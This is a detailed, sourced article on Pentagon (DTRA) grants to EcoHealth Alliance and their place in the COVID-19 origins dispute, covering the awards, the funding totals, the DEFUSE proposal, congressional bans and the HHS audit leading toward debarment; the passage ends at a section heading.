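# Defense Threat Reduction Agency grants to EcoHealth Alliance and the COVID-19 origins debate

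## What the Pentagon paid EcoHealth Alliance to do, 2013 to 2023

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) is the part of the US Department of Defense that counters weapons of mass destruction. Between 2013 and 2023 it paid more than $40 million to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from animals to people. The money funded a software tool for spotting outbreaks, as well as disease surveillance and training abroad, including surveys of bat viruses in Asia and the Middle East.

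After 2020 these payments became part of the argument over the origin of COVID-19, because EcoHealth had also passed US government money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory that studies bat coronaviruses in the Chinese city where the first known outbreak occurred. Where the Pentagon's money went, how well it was supervised, and where the virus came from are separate questions. The quality of supervision on a grant in Jordan, for example, would not show what happened in Wuhan or whether EcoHealth's work in China was sound.

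### The agency, the nonprofit and the Wuhan grant

DTRA's official mission, as TheBlaze quotes it, includes a duty to "prevent, reduce, and counter WMD [weapons of mass destruction] and emerging threats". Some of the agency's money comes through Cooperative Threat Reduction, a Pentagon programme that works with partner countries to reduce weapons and disease threats abroad. Its Biological Threat Reduction Program pays for training and for biosurveillance, the systematic collection of samples and health data to find dangerous pathogens early.

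*Evaluating Zoonotic Viral Sharing Among Bats, Primates, and People* (2022), the released text of a Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) grant for work in southern Tanzania, gives the reasons for sampling wild animals with the agency's money. The grant went to the company Metabiota and the University of California, Davis, not to EcoHealth. Ebola and Marburg viruses probably live in African bats, and both are on US government lists of pathogens that matter for biodefence, but scientists knew little about how they circulate in nature. The grantees proposed to test bats, monkeys and villagers, to add the results to what DTRA knew about possible biological weapons, and to train Tanzanians to detect such viruses. A laboratory that can identify Ebola after a natural spillover (the passage of a pathogen from an animal species into people or livestock) can also identify it after an attack.

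EcoHealth was a natural applicant for this kind of grant. The Intercept (2022) reported that it had received more than $118 million in grants and contracts from US agencies, and that its president, the parasitologist Peter Daszak, distributed much of the money to laboratories around the world. The US Agency for International Development gave it more than the Pentagon did. CounterPunch's *Militarized Pandemic Science* (2020), a reprint of an investigation by the journalist Sam Husseini, traced about a third of EcoHealth's federal income to the Pentagon and at least $64.7 million to USAID, most or all of it through a virus-hunting programme called PREDICT.

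The money for Wuhan came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. On 27 May 2014, NIH's *Notice of Award* (2014) granted EcoHealth $666,442 for the first year of a five-year project. NIH's *Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence* (2014) describes a combination of fieldwork in China, mathematical models, and laboratory studies, in cells and in animals, of which species a coronavirus could infect. EcoHealth held the prime award, which it received directly from NIH, and passed part of the money to the Wuhan institute as a subaward. NIH (2022) confirmed this arrangement in the letter that ended it, under grant number R01AI110964, which is an NIH number, not a Pentagon one. In CBS News' *Why it matters that the NIH canceled a coronavirus research grant*, Daszak said the collaboration cost about $100,000 a year.

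### The awards

The broadest official count on the Pentagon side is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of DoD Funds Provided to the People's Republic of China* (2024). It covers 13 DTRA projects from 2014 through 2023 and concludes that none of the money went to China or to enhancing pathogens (laboratory changes that could make them more transmissible or harmful), though the inspector general relied on DTRA to identify the projects.

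The public version of that review does not list the projects. *Why Did A Pentagon Subagency Dedicated To Countering WMDs Give $37.5 Million*, a Daily Caller News Foundation article that is hostile to EcoHealth but based on federal spending records, gives rounded sums for most of them. HigherGov's *HDTRA12010029*, an entry in a database of government awards, gives exact figures for Jordan, and NTD's *DOD Awards New $3 Million Grant to EcoHealth Alliance* gives them for the Philippines.

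| Where | Subject | When | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Rift Valley fever | from 2014 | nearly $10 million | Daily Caller News Foundation |
| Western Asia | Bat-borne diseases | from 2017 | nearly $6.5 million | Daily Caller News Foundation |
| Peninsular Malaysia | Henipaviruses and filoviruses | 2017–2018 | $1.6 million | Daily Caller News Foundation |
| Tanzania | Haemorrhagic fever | 2020 | $5 million | Daily Caller News Foundation |
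| Liberia | Pathogens that cause fever | 2020 | $5 million | Daily Caller News Foundation |
| Jordan | MERS coronavirus and avian influenza | September 2020 to June 2024 | $3,924,953 | HigherGov |
| Philippines | Viral spillover from wildlife | December 2022 to December 2025 (planned) | $2,987,827 | NTD |
| No single country | Outbreak-detection software | by 2023 | $7.4 million | DoD Office of Inspector General |

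The Malaysian viruses, henipaviruses and filoviruses, are among the most lethal that bats carry. Henipaviruses include Nipah, and filoviruses include Ebola and Marburg. The Philippine grant began on 12 December 2022 and is titled "reducing the threat of viral spillover from wildlife in the Philippines". The titles of the Jordanian and South African grants also begin with "reducing the threat".

Award HDTRA12010029 funded work in Jordan on avian influenza and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that people catch from camels. It also aimed to strengthen disease surveillance in the wider region. DTRA made the award, worth $2,956,309, on 29 September 2020. It later added about a third to that sum and moved the end date from September 2023 to June 2024. HigherGov traces the original sum to the Cooperative Threat Reduction account. DTRA was therefore paying EcoHealth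 for coronavirus work, and it began this new project nine months into the pandemic.

Apart from the fieldwork, EcoHealth worked with DTRA's science office to build software called GRITS, according to DVIDS's *Predicting The Next Epidemic*, a Defense Department article. The inspector general gives the full name as the Global Rapid Identification Tool System, while its developers, Huff, Breit and colleagues, call it the Global Rapid Identification of Threats System. It was an application for a larger cloud service that predicted health threats to soldiers and civilians. GRITS used natural language processing, the automatic analysis of ordinary text, to find signs of infectious disease in online news, blogs and bulletins from ProMED, an outbreak-reporting network, and put what it found on a map. The idea was that a local newspaper might report a cluster of odd illnesses before a health ministry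 heard about it.

### Bats in Western Asia

EcoHealth's largest bat survey for which detailed results are public is the Western Asia Bat Research Network, or WAB-Net. Phelps, Hamel and colleagues (2019) made the case for it in *Bat Research Networks and Viral Surveillance*. They counted publications on bats and bat viruses by country and found that more than half of the 20 countries in the region had no published research on bat coronaviruses. The region's bats were worth testing because bats are the likely evolutionary source of the MERS virus. In addition, nearly 40% of faecal samples from lesser horseshoe bats in Slovenia, a species that also lives in Western Asia, had tested positive for coronaviruses related to the one that caused SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) in 2002.

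The network had four research questions: whether a greater variety of bats goes with a greater variety of viruses, whether damaged habitats and contact with people raise infection rates in bats, how the mix of coronaviruses differs across a species' range, and how bats and their coronaviruses evolved together. It also had a conservation purpose. Phelps and colleagues argued that activities that threaten bats, such as hunting and clearing forest, also bring people into contact with bat viruses, so one programme could serve both purposes.

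Several records together leave little doubt that DTRA funded WAB-Net, though none is a signed acknowledgement. Boğaziçi University's *EcoHealth Alliance (EHA) USA* lists an EcoHealth-funded project titled "Understanding the Risk of Bat-Borne Zoonotic Disease Emergence in Western Asia". Rasit Bilgin, a researcher at the Istanbul university, co-authored the network's papers. The Daily Caller News Foundation found that DTRA paid for a project described in almost the same words, starting in 2017. The network also obtained approval for its animal work from a US Army review office, and DTRA's standard grant terms require that office's approval before any research on live vertebrates.

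The fieldwork began in August 2018 at a cave in north-western Turkey and ended in January 2022 at a tunnel in Oman. *Distribution of bat species in Western Asia* (Phelps, Al Abdulasalam and colleagues, 2024) describes the trapping. About half an hour before sunset, the team set up mist nets, which are fine and nearly invisible, or harp traps, which are frames strung with vertical lines, across a flight path or the mouth of a cave. They trapped for nearly five hours on an average night and stopped early if they had more bats than they could handle safely. They put each bat in its own cloth bag and hung the bag somewhere quiet.

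They then recorded the bat's sex, age class and reproductive state, measured its forearm and weighed it. If they were unsure of the species, they also measured the bat's ears, tail and feet, or recorded its calls. They later checked the identification of some animals of each species at each site against a stretch of DNA. For virus testing, the network trained local scientists to take saliva, faeces, blood and urine without killing the animal. The field teams wore N95 masks, eye protection and two pairs of gloves. They released the bats at once where they had caught them.

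By the end they had records of 4,278 bats of 41 species, about 43% of the species known from the countries they visited. They worked at 50 sites: 13 in Turkey, ten in Georgia, eight in Jordan, six each in Armenia and Azerbaijan, five in Oman and two in Pakistan. The Daily Caller News Foundation had written that it was unclear whether this grant involved any activity in China. The trapping sites, listed with coordinates and dates, were all outside China, but the list doesn't show where every sample was tested.

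The 2024 paper contains much less information about coronaviruses. It lists the study of coronavirus diversity and prevalence as a purpose of the network, but its data files record the bats' species and measurements, where they roosted and the condition of the sites, not what viruses they carried. The 2019 review came out only seven months after trapping began, and it takes its coronavirus findings from earlier work by others. The two papers therefore document EcoHealth's work with the animals in detail, but reveal much less about what DTRA learned from the samples.

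### How one award worked

The most complete paperwork is for grant HDTRA1-19-1-0033, which had nothing to do with bats. In February 2022, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2022) released 59 pages on the grant in response to a public records request from the president of a group called America's Survival. The pages include the statement of work, which sets out what the recipient must do.

The project studied Rift Valley fever in South Africa. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which causes nearly all infected pregnant sheep and cattle to abort and can kill up to 90% of young animals. People usually get a flu-like illness, though a few develop hepatitis, bleeding or brain inflammation. An earlier five-year DTRA project had found that only about 30% of livestock had antibodies to the virus in the Free State and Northern Cape, where farmers had lost an estimated $26.1 million in the 2010–2011 outbreak.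 In a quiet period, about 3.2% of sheep there acquired antibodies each year. In parts of KwaZulu-Natal, where nobody had reported the disease, preliminary work by the project's partners put the yearly figure at 54%, suggesting that the virus was spreading unnoticed.

DTRA signed the new grant on 15 August 2019. It committed to one year, at $998,464, and set prices for four optional years, each a little under $1 million. DTRA could pay for each additional year's work but did not have to. Under the agency's terms, each additional year depended on available funds and on DTRA's technical monitor judging performance satisfactory.

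On 24 March 2020, DTRA folded all four options into the base award "for mission continuity". This raised the award's value to $4,989,014 and moved its end date from August 2020 to August 2024. The new total is exactly the sum of the five original prices, and EcoHealth took on no work beyond the original plan, though in a spending database the change can look like almost $4 million in new money given in the first weeks of the pandemic. DTRA no longer had to decide each summer whether to continue. EcoHealth still drew the money in 60 monthly instalments of about $83,000.

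Two officials oversaw the award. Only the grants officer could change its terms. The grants officer's representative, a DTRA employee, monitored technical progress and required reports. The representative was to raise any problem with EcoHealth first, then with the grants officer if EcoHealth did not fix it. The clause defining this job required a short memorandum after any visit to EcoHealth's premises but did not require visits. EcoHealth had to submit a progress report and a financial report to DTRA by 1 July each year, present at an annual review, provide yearly data on the samples it held, and submit a comprehensive final report within 90 days of the award's end.

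The statement of work is specific about what happened in the field:

- **Mosquitoes.** Researchers would trap them weekly in the wet season at about five seasonally flooded hollows in the Free State and Northern Cape, and test them for the virus. They would also keep mosquito eggs dry for varying periods and then hatch them in a containment laboratory, to find out how the virus might survive between outbreaks.
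- **Sheep and people.** They would go on testing the same flock of sheep until they had followed it for eight years, and would take blood from livestock and people in KwaZulu-Natal, with a ceiling of 158 households for the livestock.
- **Forecasts and training.** They would build an early-warning system, survey farmers about their losses, and train at least four graduate students and a postdoctoral researcher.

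None of these tasks calls for altering the virus. The grant's general terms include rules for recombinant DNA research, but these are standard conditions for any recipient who does such research, and the statement of work includes no recombinant DNA research.

### Adding up the money

Published totals run from about $37 million to $46.7 million. Most of the spread comes from counting different things.

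In CounterPunch, Husseini counted just under $39 million in Pentagon contracts, grants and subcontracts from 2013 to 2020, including $34.6 million from DTRA. The Daily Caller News Foundation later counted $37.5 million from DTRA alone, across nine contracts and grants since 2013. The Washington Free Beacon's *Biden Administration Doles Out $250K to Wuhan Lab-Linked Group* puts the DTRA total at $37 million. Husseini's total includes more than $4 million from other parts of the Pentagon, while the Daily Caller News Foundation's includes about $2.9 million of DTRA money that his does not. That $2.9 million is almost exactly the original size of the Jordan award, which DTRA made less than three months before Husseini published. A delay in the federal records would explain the omission, though this is a guess.

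The DoD Office of Inspector General counted $46.7 million for 2014 through 2023, including $44.5 million in prime awards and $2.2 million that EcoHealth received as a subawardee through another recipient of DTRA money. This period starts a year later than the press counts and ends at least two years later, so it includes the Philippine grant. A search for awards made directly to EcoHealth would miss the $2.2 million.

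The $7.4 million for GRITS appears to be in addition to the $46.7 million. After giving the larger figure, the inspector general writes that DTRA "also provided" the smaller one. The 13 projects are described as "biosurveillance studies and training in various foreign countries", which would be an odd way to describe GRITS, a text-mining program. If the money is additional, DTRA's total comes to $54.1 million.

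Still, the $46.7 million probably includes the $7.4 million for GRITS. The seven field projects in the table add up to roughly $35 million, about $9.5 million less than the inspector general's figure for prime awards, and GRITS would fill most of that gap. Without it, DTRA must have made several million dollars' worth of other grants that the press tallies did not itemise. The extra grants on record are small. One is the $250,000 in the Washington Free Beacon's headline, and the other is an award that Nightingale reported in *EcoHealth received nearly $400,000 grant to research 'combating weapons of mass destruction'*. Only DTRA's own list of the 13 projects could confirm whether GRITS is included.

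## How the grants entered the COVID-19 origins dispute, 2020 to 2023

EcoHealth first came under political attack over its NIH money. On 24 April 2020, NIH terminated the grant behind the Wuhan collaboration after criticism from President Trump and some Republican lawmakers, according to the American Institute of Physics. Ten days later Cliff Kincaid, the president of America's Survival, completed a request to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency for its files on an EcoHealth grant. He cited the award number for the Rift Valley fever project in South Africa. The agency took more than 21 months to answer, and by then journalists had pieced together most of the story from spending databases.

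### The Pentagon money becomes news

On 16 December 2020 the website Independent Science News published Husseini's *Peter Daszak’s EcoHealth Alliance Has Hidden Almost $40 Million In Pentagon Funding* (2020), the first tally of EcoHealth's Pentagon money. Daszak was already controversial. In February 2020 he had drafted a letter in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, that dismissed a laboratory origin as a conspiracy theory. He also sat on both international committees then examining where the virus came from, despite EcoHealth's ties to the Wuhan institute. Husseini's publisher presented the military money as a "significant new dimension" to the controversy around him, and potentially to the origins of the pandemic.

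In the article, which CounterPunch reprinted, Husseini accused EcoHealth of concealing its military ties and promoting the idea that disease is a security threat. Daszak had compared pandemics to terrorist attacks, and one of EcoHealth's policy advisers, David Franz, had commanded Fort Detrick, the main US biodefence centre. The charge of concealment is only partly fair. Husseini took most of his figures from public databases, and EcoHealth's website did name the Defense Department as a funder. But the disclosure was in a conflict-of-interest policy beneath the privacy policy, and it listed the department last, after much smaller funders. EcoHealth also did not answer Husseini's emails and voicemails asking for financial information.

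Other outlets took up the story in 2021. The Daily Caller News Foundation compared DTRA's $37.5 million with the $600,000 in NIH money that EcoHealth had passed to Wuhan. On 23 September, The Intercept reported on a leaked EcoHealth proposal to a different Pentagon agency, and the House of Representatives voted to cut off EcoHealth's defence funding. The next day, the Washington Free Beacon reported that DTRA had given EcoHealth another $253,279 in July, its first such grant under President Biden.

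More criticism followed the Philippine grant of December 2022. NTD reported the grant in January 2023 and quoted a letter in which three Republican congressmen, James Comer, Steve Scalise and Jim Jordan, called it "unconscionable" to keep funding EcoHealth. The letter was addressed to Anthony Fauci, the former head of NIH's infectious disease institute, and concerned an NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses in Myanmar, Laos and Vietnam. The passages NTD quoted did not mention the Philippines or DTRA.

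### Did the money reach Wuhan?

At a public hearing of a House Armed Services subcommittee on 4 May 2021, Representative Trent Kelly, the panel's senior Republican, asked Pentagon officials what risk analysis they had done. He also asked how the Wuhan institute had become "the partner of choice for U.S. government agencies" despite its ties to the Chinese military, The Washington Times (2021) reported. Rhys Williams, DTRA's acting director, replied that the agency had looked thoroughly at its programmes and that "to the best of our knowledge" none of its money to EcoHealth had gone to the institute. Brandi Vann, an acting assistant secretary of defense, said a review across the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes had found no such funding either.

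Williams's denial covered only one agency's money and one laboratory. In December, The Washington Times reported it as a statement that no Pentagon funds had gone to China, a much broader claim than the one it had quoted in May.

His caution was reasonable, because US money had already reached Wuhan without appearing in the public record. Senator Joni Ernst and Representative Mike Gallagher explained how in a letter to the Pentagon's inspector general (Office of Senator Ernst, 2024). Organisations that receive a federal award must report the subawards they make, but nobody has to report what the subrecipients then pass on. EcoHealth was required to report nearly $600,000 in NIH money that it sent to the Wuhan institute but did not, and blamed advice from its accountants. More than $800,000 from USAID went first to the University of California, Davis, then to EcoHealth and then to Wuhan, so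 the last payment did not have to be reported.

The Daily Caller News Foundation's finding that none of DTRA's awards appeared to involve China is weaker because a search of the same database before April 2020 would have missed at least $1.4 million that went to Wuhan. The press tallies were also incomplete. Ernst and Gallagher list a $3 million DTRA award for surveillance in India that the Daily Caller News Foundation did not itemise. That award would fill about a third of the gap between the itemised field projects and the inspector general's total.

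DTRA's own review is better evidence, because the agency held the grant files. Critics who had reason to look for a link did not find one either. Ernst and Gallagher accused EcoHealth of deceiving the government, yet they wrote that the Defense Department "did not approve funding for EcoHealth's research at the Wuhan Institute". Representative Guy Reschenthaler led the House effort to defund EcoHealth. In his office's press release, *House Passes Reschenthaler Amendment Defunding EcoHealth Alliance* (2021), he attributed $1.1 million that had reached Wuhan to USAID and nearly $600,000 to NIH's infectious disease institute, but none to the Pentagon. Together with the inspector general's later finding that no DTRA project money went to China, this evidence leaves very little support for the claim that DTRA paid for work in Wuhan.

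A looser version of the claim is that Pentagon money covered EcoHealth's other work and so freed money for Wuhan. This is hard to disprove, since any large grant that helps pay for a nonprofit's offices and staff makes the rest of its work easier. But NIH was deliberately funding the Wuhan collaboration, and EcoHealth could have continued it without DTRA money. The collaboration cost about $100,000 a year, roughly 15% of what NIH awarded for the project's first year, and Daszak told CBS News that NIH had approved the Wuhan institute as a partner in advance.

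### The "weapons research" label

A 2021 New York Post article put the most alarming description of the grants in its headline, *Pentagon gave millions to EcoHealth Alliance for weapons research program*. The Post found that $33.85 million, 90% of EcoHealth's awards from DTRA, came through a single programme. It said most of the Pentagon money went to "murky research on countering biological weapons".

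The label comes from the way the government files its grants. It lists each one under a funding programme, alongside the programme's official description, whatever the grant is for. DTRA's programme supports research for "combating or countering Weapons of Mass Destruction". NTD quoted those words in its report on the Philippine wildlife grant, as did The Washington Times for the survey of bats in Western Asia. The Rift Valley fever grant, which paid for trapping mosquitoes and testing sheep, came out of an open call for "Basic Research for Combating Weapons of Mass Destruction". The size of the awards also follows from the programme's terms. According to NTD, it pays between $100,000 and $1 million a year over five years, and several of EcoHealth's grants came to about $5 million.

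The work still had a military purpose, because biosurveillance also serves to detect attacks. Husseini objected that such work is "dual use", meaning that the same knowledge and virus samples can serve defence or attack, so only the stated goals differ. He quoted Franz, who had said of Iraq's alleged weapons programmes that in biology everything is dual use. This is true of most research on dangerous pathogens, including research funded by health agencies, so it cannot show that a particular grant was weapons work without evidence about the tasks themselves.

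DTRA eventually supplied such evidence for the Rift Valley fever grant in the 59 pages it sent Kincaid on 17 February 2022. It used Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects trade secrets and confidential business information, to withhold commercial and financial details that EcoHealth had supplied under an assurance of confidentiality. It used Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy, to withhold some people's names, salaries, email addresses and mobile numbers. The agency did not invoke Exemption 1, which covers classified information. Kincaid had 90 days to appeal. The released pages show that weapons development was not a stated task of that grant, but they don't cover the other grants, for most of which the public had only titles and short descriptions.

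### DEFUSE, a proposal to a different agency

A proposal leaked in September 2021 made the Pentagon's role harder to follow because it involved a second Pentagon agency with initials similar to DTRA's. In March 2018, EcoHealth had asked the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, for $14,209,245 over three and a half years for work on bat viruses. DARPA rejected the proposal. The bat virus surveys that the Pentagon did fund were paid for by DTRA.

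EcoHealth Alliance's *Project DEFUSE* (2018), a proposal to DARPA, had two aims. The first was to predict which coronaviruses related to SARS might spill over into people, by sampling bats in caves in Yunnan, in south-western China, and combining computer models with laboratory work, some of it on altered viruses. The second was to lower the risk by boosting the bats' immunity so that they would shed less virus. Soldiers would get an app showing where bats were likely to carry dangerous viruses. EcoHealth would manage partners in North Carolina, Singapore, California and Wuhan, as well as a US government wildlife laboratory. It told DARPA that the planned laboratory work was exempt from gain-of-function concerns, and cited its DTRA projects as evidence that it already had military approval for animal research.

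DEFUSE matters to the origins debate because EcoHealth and the Wuhan institute proposed, less than two years before the outbreak in Wuhan, to collect and alter viruses from the same broad group as the one that causes COVID-19. Emails published by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know in December 2023 added to the suspicion. Ernst and Gallagher cite one in which Daszak told colleagues he would "downplay the non-US focus of this proposal", and a collaborator's comment that US researchers "will likely freak out" at the planned safety precautions. The two lawmakers say EcoHealth deliberately left out its plan to do the experiments in Wuhan. That goes too far, because the proposal names the Wuhan institute and assigns it the testing of samples and some of the laboratory and mouse work. But the emails do suggest the applicants wanted Wuhan's share to look smaller than it was.

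The rejected proposal shows what the applicants wanted to do, but not whether anyone later did part of it with other money. The laboratory's records could help to settle that question. The Intercept noted in 2022 that the NIH-funded experiments described in detail in the available documents used viruses too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have caused it, but that critical records were still missing. Daszak told The Intercept that he had looked at every document from people arguing for a laboratory origin and found no evidence, only "implied motives", databases taken offline and innuendo. In 2021, according to the Washington Free Beacon, one US intelligence agency favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence and four favoured natural exposure with low confidence.

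None of this shows what DTRA paid for. A reader who learned in the same week that "the Pentagon" had funded EcoHealth and that EcoHealth had asked "the Pentagon" to fund work with Wuhan could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the funding was for that work.

### Should DTRA have kept paying?

Critics had a stronger case when they questioned DTRA's decision to keep funding EcoHealth. That criticism holds even if EcoHealth spent all the money as intended and the virus came from a market animal.

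The dispute over access to the Wuhan laboratory began in July 2020, when NIH offered to restore EcoHealth's grant on certain conditions. According to Michigan Public (2020), EcoHealth would have to obtain a sample of the virus that the laboratory had sequenced, arrange for outsiders to inspect the laboratory, and find out what had happened to one of the laboratory's scientists. In November 2021 and again in January 2022, NIH asked for the laboratory notebooks and electronic files from work it had funded in Wuhan. It never received them, and on 19 August 2022 it terminated the Wuhan institute's subaward. DTRA's Philippine grant began less than four months later.

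A year earlier, Jason Foster, founder of the watchdog group Empower Oversight, had argued in the Washington Free Beacon that EcoHealth had refused congressional requests for documents and that the government should stop funding organisations that "refuse to be transparent about how they use the money". In 2022 Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers told The Intercept that EcoHealth should not get "a dime of taxpayer funds" until it was completely open. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, found it disturbing that money kept going to a grantee that NIH said had repeatedly and seriously broken its grant terms. McMorris Rodgers and Ebright were criticising NIH, but their reasoning also applies to DTRA.

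Daszak said he was cooperating fully, and the missing notebooks belonged to the Wuhan institute, which NIH described as unable to fulfil its duties. Despite its complaints, NIH gave EcoHealth a new grant on 21 September 2022, when two others were already running. No agency had yet suspended EcoHealth from federal funding, so DTRA was free to make an award. But a prime recipient is responsible for its subrecipients, and DTRA was relying on EcoHealth to manage foreign partners in several countries, so NIH's experience was a good reason to examine EcoHealth closely before sending more money. Williams had told Congress that DTRA reviewed its dealings with nonprofits to keep risk down, but he gave no detail on how it weighed a dispute like this one. The Defense Department did not respond when the Daily Caller News Foundation and the Washington Free Beacon asked about the grants in 2021.

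Some scientists also doubted that searching for viruses was worth the risk. Alina Chan, co-author of a book on the origin of COVID-19, told The Intercept that hunting for new bat coronaviruses had "not significantly contributed to the pandemic response". The Intercept added that people collecting samples can catch the viruses they are looking for. But scientists who protested NIH's termination of the grant in 2020 said it had deprived the world of "highly regarded science" that could help control the pandemic, and Daszak told CBS News that reviewers had put the grant in the top 3% of those NIH considered the year before. Fauci argued that researchers had to find out what was circulating in bats that might threaten people. This dispute applies directly to DTRA's bat surveys, but much less to its work on sheep and mosquitoes.

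### What Congress banned

Reschenthaler introduced a bill in February 2021 to end all federal funding for EcoHealth. The amendment that the House adopted on 23 September applied to the Pentagon. Thomas (2021) reported in *Congress Passes National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* that the House version would have stopped all defence funding for EcoHealth and barred the Pentagon from paying for any research in China.

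The final law was far narrower. Section 735 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022*, approved on 27 December 2021, barred EcoHealth from using Pentagon money "in China on research supported by the government of China". EcoHealth could still use Pentagon money for work in other countries, or for research in China that the Chinese government did not support, and the secretary of defense could waive the ban.

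Reschenthaler (2022), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54*, offered the same restriction for the following year's bill. The text still referred to fiscal 2022, so it was probably a copy of the existing section. The restriction covered "any work to be performed by EcoHealth Alliance, Inc. in China" on research with Chinese government support. The secretary could waive it only after finding that doing so was "in the national security interests of the United States", and had to send Congress a justification within 14 days naming the Pentagon office involved, the amount, the purpose and every recipient, including third parties.

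The House Armed Services Committee separately told the secretary to report by 1 January 2022 on all defence contracts with EcoHealth. It wanted to know whether any money had gone to the Wuhan institute, what projects the Pentagon had funded in China and whether any of the work with EcoHealth was classified.

Congress put a similar ban in section 8143 of its spending act of December 2022, again with a national security waiver. The Federalist's *Congress Quietly Left the Door Open to Funneling More Tax Dollars* (2023) argued that the waiver made the restriction hollow. The more important weakness was that the ban covered only work in China. DTRA's known grants were for work elsewhere, so the ban did not stop any of them, including the Philippine grant of December 2022.

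Opponents of EcoHealth tried to widen the ban. On 27 September 2023, Griffith (2023), in *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2024*, proposed striking the ten words that limited it to Chinese-supported research in China, which would have banned all EcoHealth work paid for by that act. Ernst also sought a full ban that year. She told the Washington Free Beacon it was surprising that "Department of Defense dollars would be funding experimentation in China". A few months later, she acknowledged in her letter that the Pentagon had not funded EcoHealth's work in Wuhan.

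The final defence act for fiscal 2024 kept the restriction confined to China, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported, despite objections from White Coat Waste, the campaign group that had exposed the NIH payments to Wuhan. The act also ordered the inspector general's audit. The next year, the House tried again with a ban covering EcoHealth, the Wuhan institute and gain-of-function research. Negotiators dropped the ban because section 1055 of the same act dealt with the matter, according to *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions*, a summary by the Association of American Universities. They added that, as far as they knew, the Defense Department was not conducting gain-of-function research.

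## EcoHealth's suspension and debarment, and what they meant for Pentagon awards, 2023 to 2026

Congress never passed a full ban on Pentagon money for EcoHealth, but actions by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, had much the same effect. HHS suspended EcoHealth from new awards across the federal government on 15 May 2024, then debarred both EcoHealth and Daszak for five years on 17 January 2025. Its case concerned NIH money, mainly the grant that had paid for work in Wuhan, and none of the grounds involved a DTRA award.

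### The audit

Much of the case goes back to *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, a January 2023 audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General. It covers three NIH awards worth about $8.0 million, of which EcoHealth had passed $1.8 million to eight other organisations. The auditors checked 150 transactions and found $89,171 in costs the rules did not allow, including bonuses, tuition and travel. EcoHealth repaid the money, though it disagreed with the auditors' reading of some rules. The Intercept reported that EcoHealth put the sum at 1% of its NIH awards. That percentage is based on the full $8.0 million, but the transactions the auditors checked were worth only about a third of that.

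The auditors criticised NIH too. It had given EcoHealth little guidance on when to report unexpected results and had not followed up on an overdue report for almost two years. It had also broken federal rules in terminating the Wuhan grant in April 2020. The auditors recommended that NIH consider referring the Wuhan institute for debarment, but not EcoHealth. They told EcoHealth to submit reports on time, give immediate notice when its grants required it, secure access to its subrecipients' records and account properly for subawards. They also told NIH to make sure any future grants to EcoHealth dealt with the deficiencies, so they evidently still thought future grants were possible. HHS debarred the Wuhan institute for ten years that September, after the institute failed to answer the notice against it.

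### The charges and EcoHealth's answers

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the Wuhan grant was due on 30 September 2019, but EcoHealth didn't submit it until 3 August 2021. EcoHealth said its staff had uploaded the report in July 2019 but were locked out of NIH's system when they tried to submit it. By its account, they then tried to reach NIH by telephone, got no reply, and assumed NIH didn't need the report.

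NIH's computer logs contradict this. According to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), the final statement of the case against EcoHealth, Daszak opened the report on 24 July 2019 but did not send it to the colleague who had to submit it. EcoHealth used the system on 72 days over the next two years. The logs show a locked password on 27 July 2021, but Daszak got in that day with a different login. In an October 2021 email, he also gave another explanation, that once NIH renewed the grant, "we assumed we didn't need to" file. The lockout is the least convincing of EcoHealth's defences. Even Democratic staff in the House, who were more sympathetic to EcoHealth than the Republicans, found no records to support it.

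The dispute over virus growth is harder to judge. In 2014 the government paused funding for research likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. In 2016 NIH's infectious disease institute asked EcoHealth whether its plan to build hybrid coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth replied that the hybrids were very unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and report if they grew unusually well. The institute agreed that the pause did not apply, and wrote a version of EcoHealth's offer into the grant. If a hybrid grew more than ten times ("1 log") better than its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop work on it and tell the institute. From June 2018 the comparison was with natural strains instead, and EcoHealth had to notify the institute immediately.

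The late report described an experiment in which the Wuhan laboratory infected mice with hybrid viruses. Some of the hybrids killed more of the mice, and virus levels appeared to exceed the limit. EcoHealth answered that NIH had misread the results and that EcoHealth's fourth-year report, from April 2018, had already described the same experiment. NIH staff compared the two reports and thought they more likely than not described different experiments. The inspector general's auditors did not assess the science.

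Even if EcoHealth was right about the experiment, an entry in an annual report is not immediate notice, as the House subcommittee investigating the pandemic pointed out. EcoHealth's best excuse may be that NIH accidentally left the growth condition out of the award notice for the fourth year, when, by EcoHealth's account, the experiment took place. But HHS held that the condition applied throughout, and EcoHealth almost certainly knew about it, having proposed a similar one itself. Neither account would link the experiment to the pandemic, because the viruses used were only distantly related to SARS-CoV-2.

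The Wuhan institute's notebooks could have shown whether there had been one experiment or two. EcoHealth told NIH that it had no copies and had forwarded both of NIH's requests to Wuhan but received no answer. Daszak later testified that EcoHealth was not required to have the original notebooks or to produce them. HHS cited 45 CFR 75.364, which gives a funding agency access to records relevant to its award. NIH had told EcoHealth that this included a subrecipient's records. HHS added that EcoHealth had not questioned NIH's authority when it received the requests.

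EcoHealth was responsible for its contract with the institute, and the contract lacked a required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. The clause might not have helped, because EcoHealth could not force a Chinese state laboratory to hand over its records, and the institute did not respond even when HHS moved to debar it. The auditors accepted that the institute had cooperated for several years before the outbreak. EcoHealth also chose to forward NIH's letters without explicitly asking for the notebooks, a decision the subcommittee criticised.

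### From the hearing to the debarment

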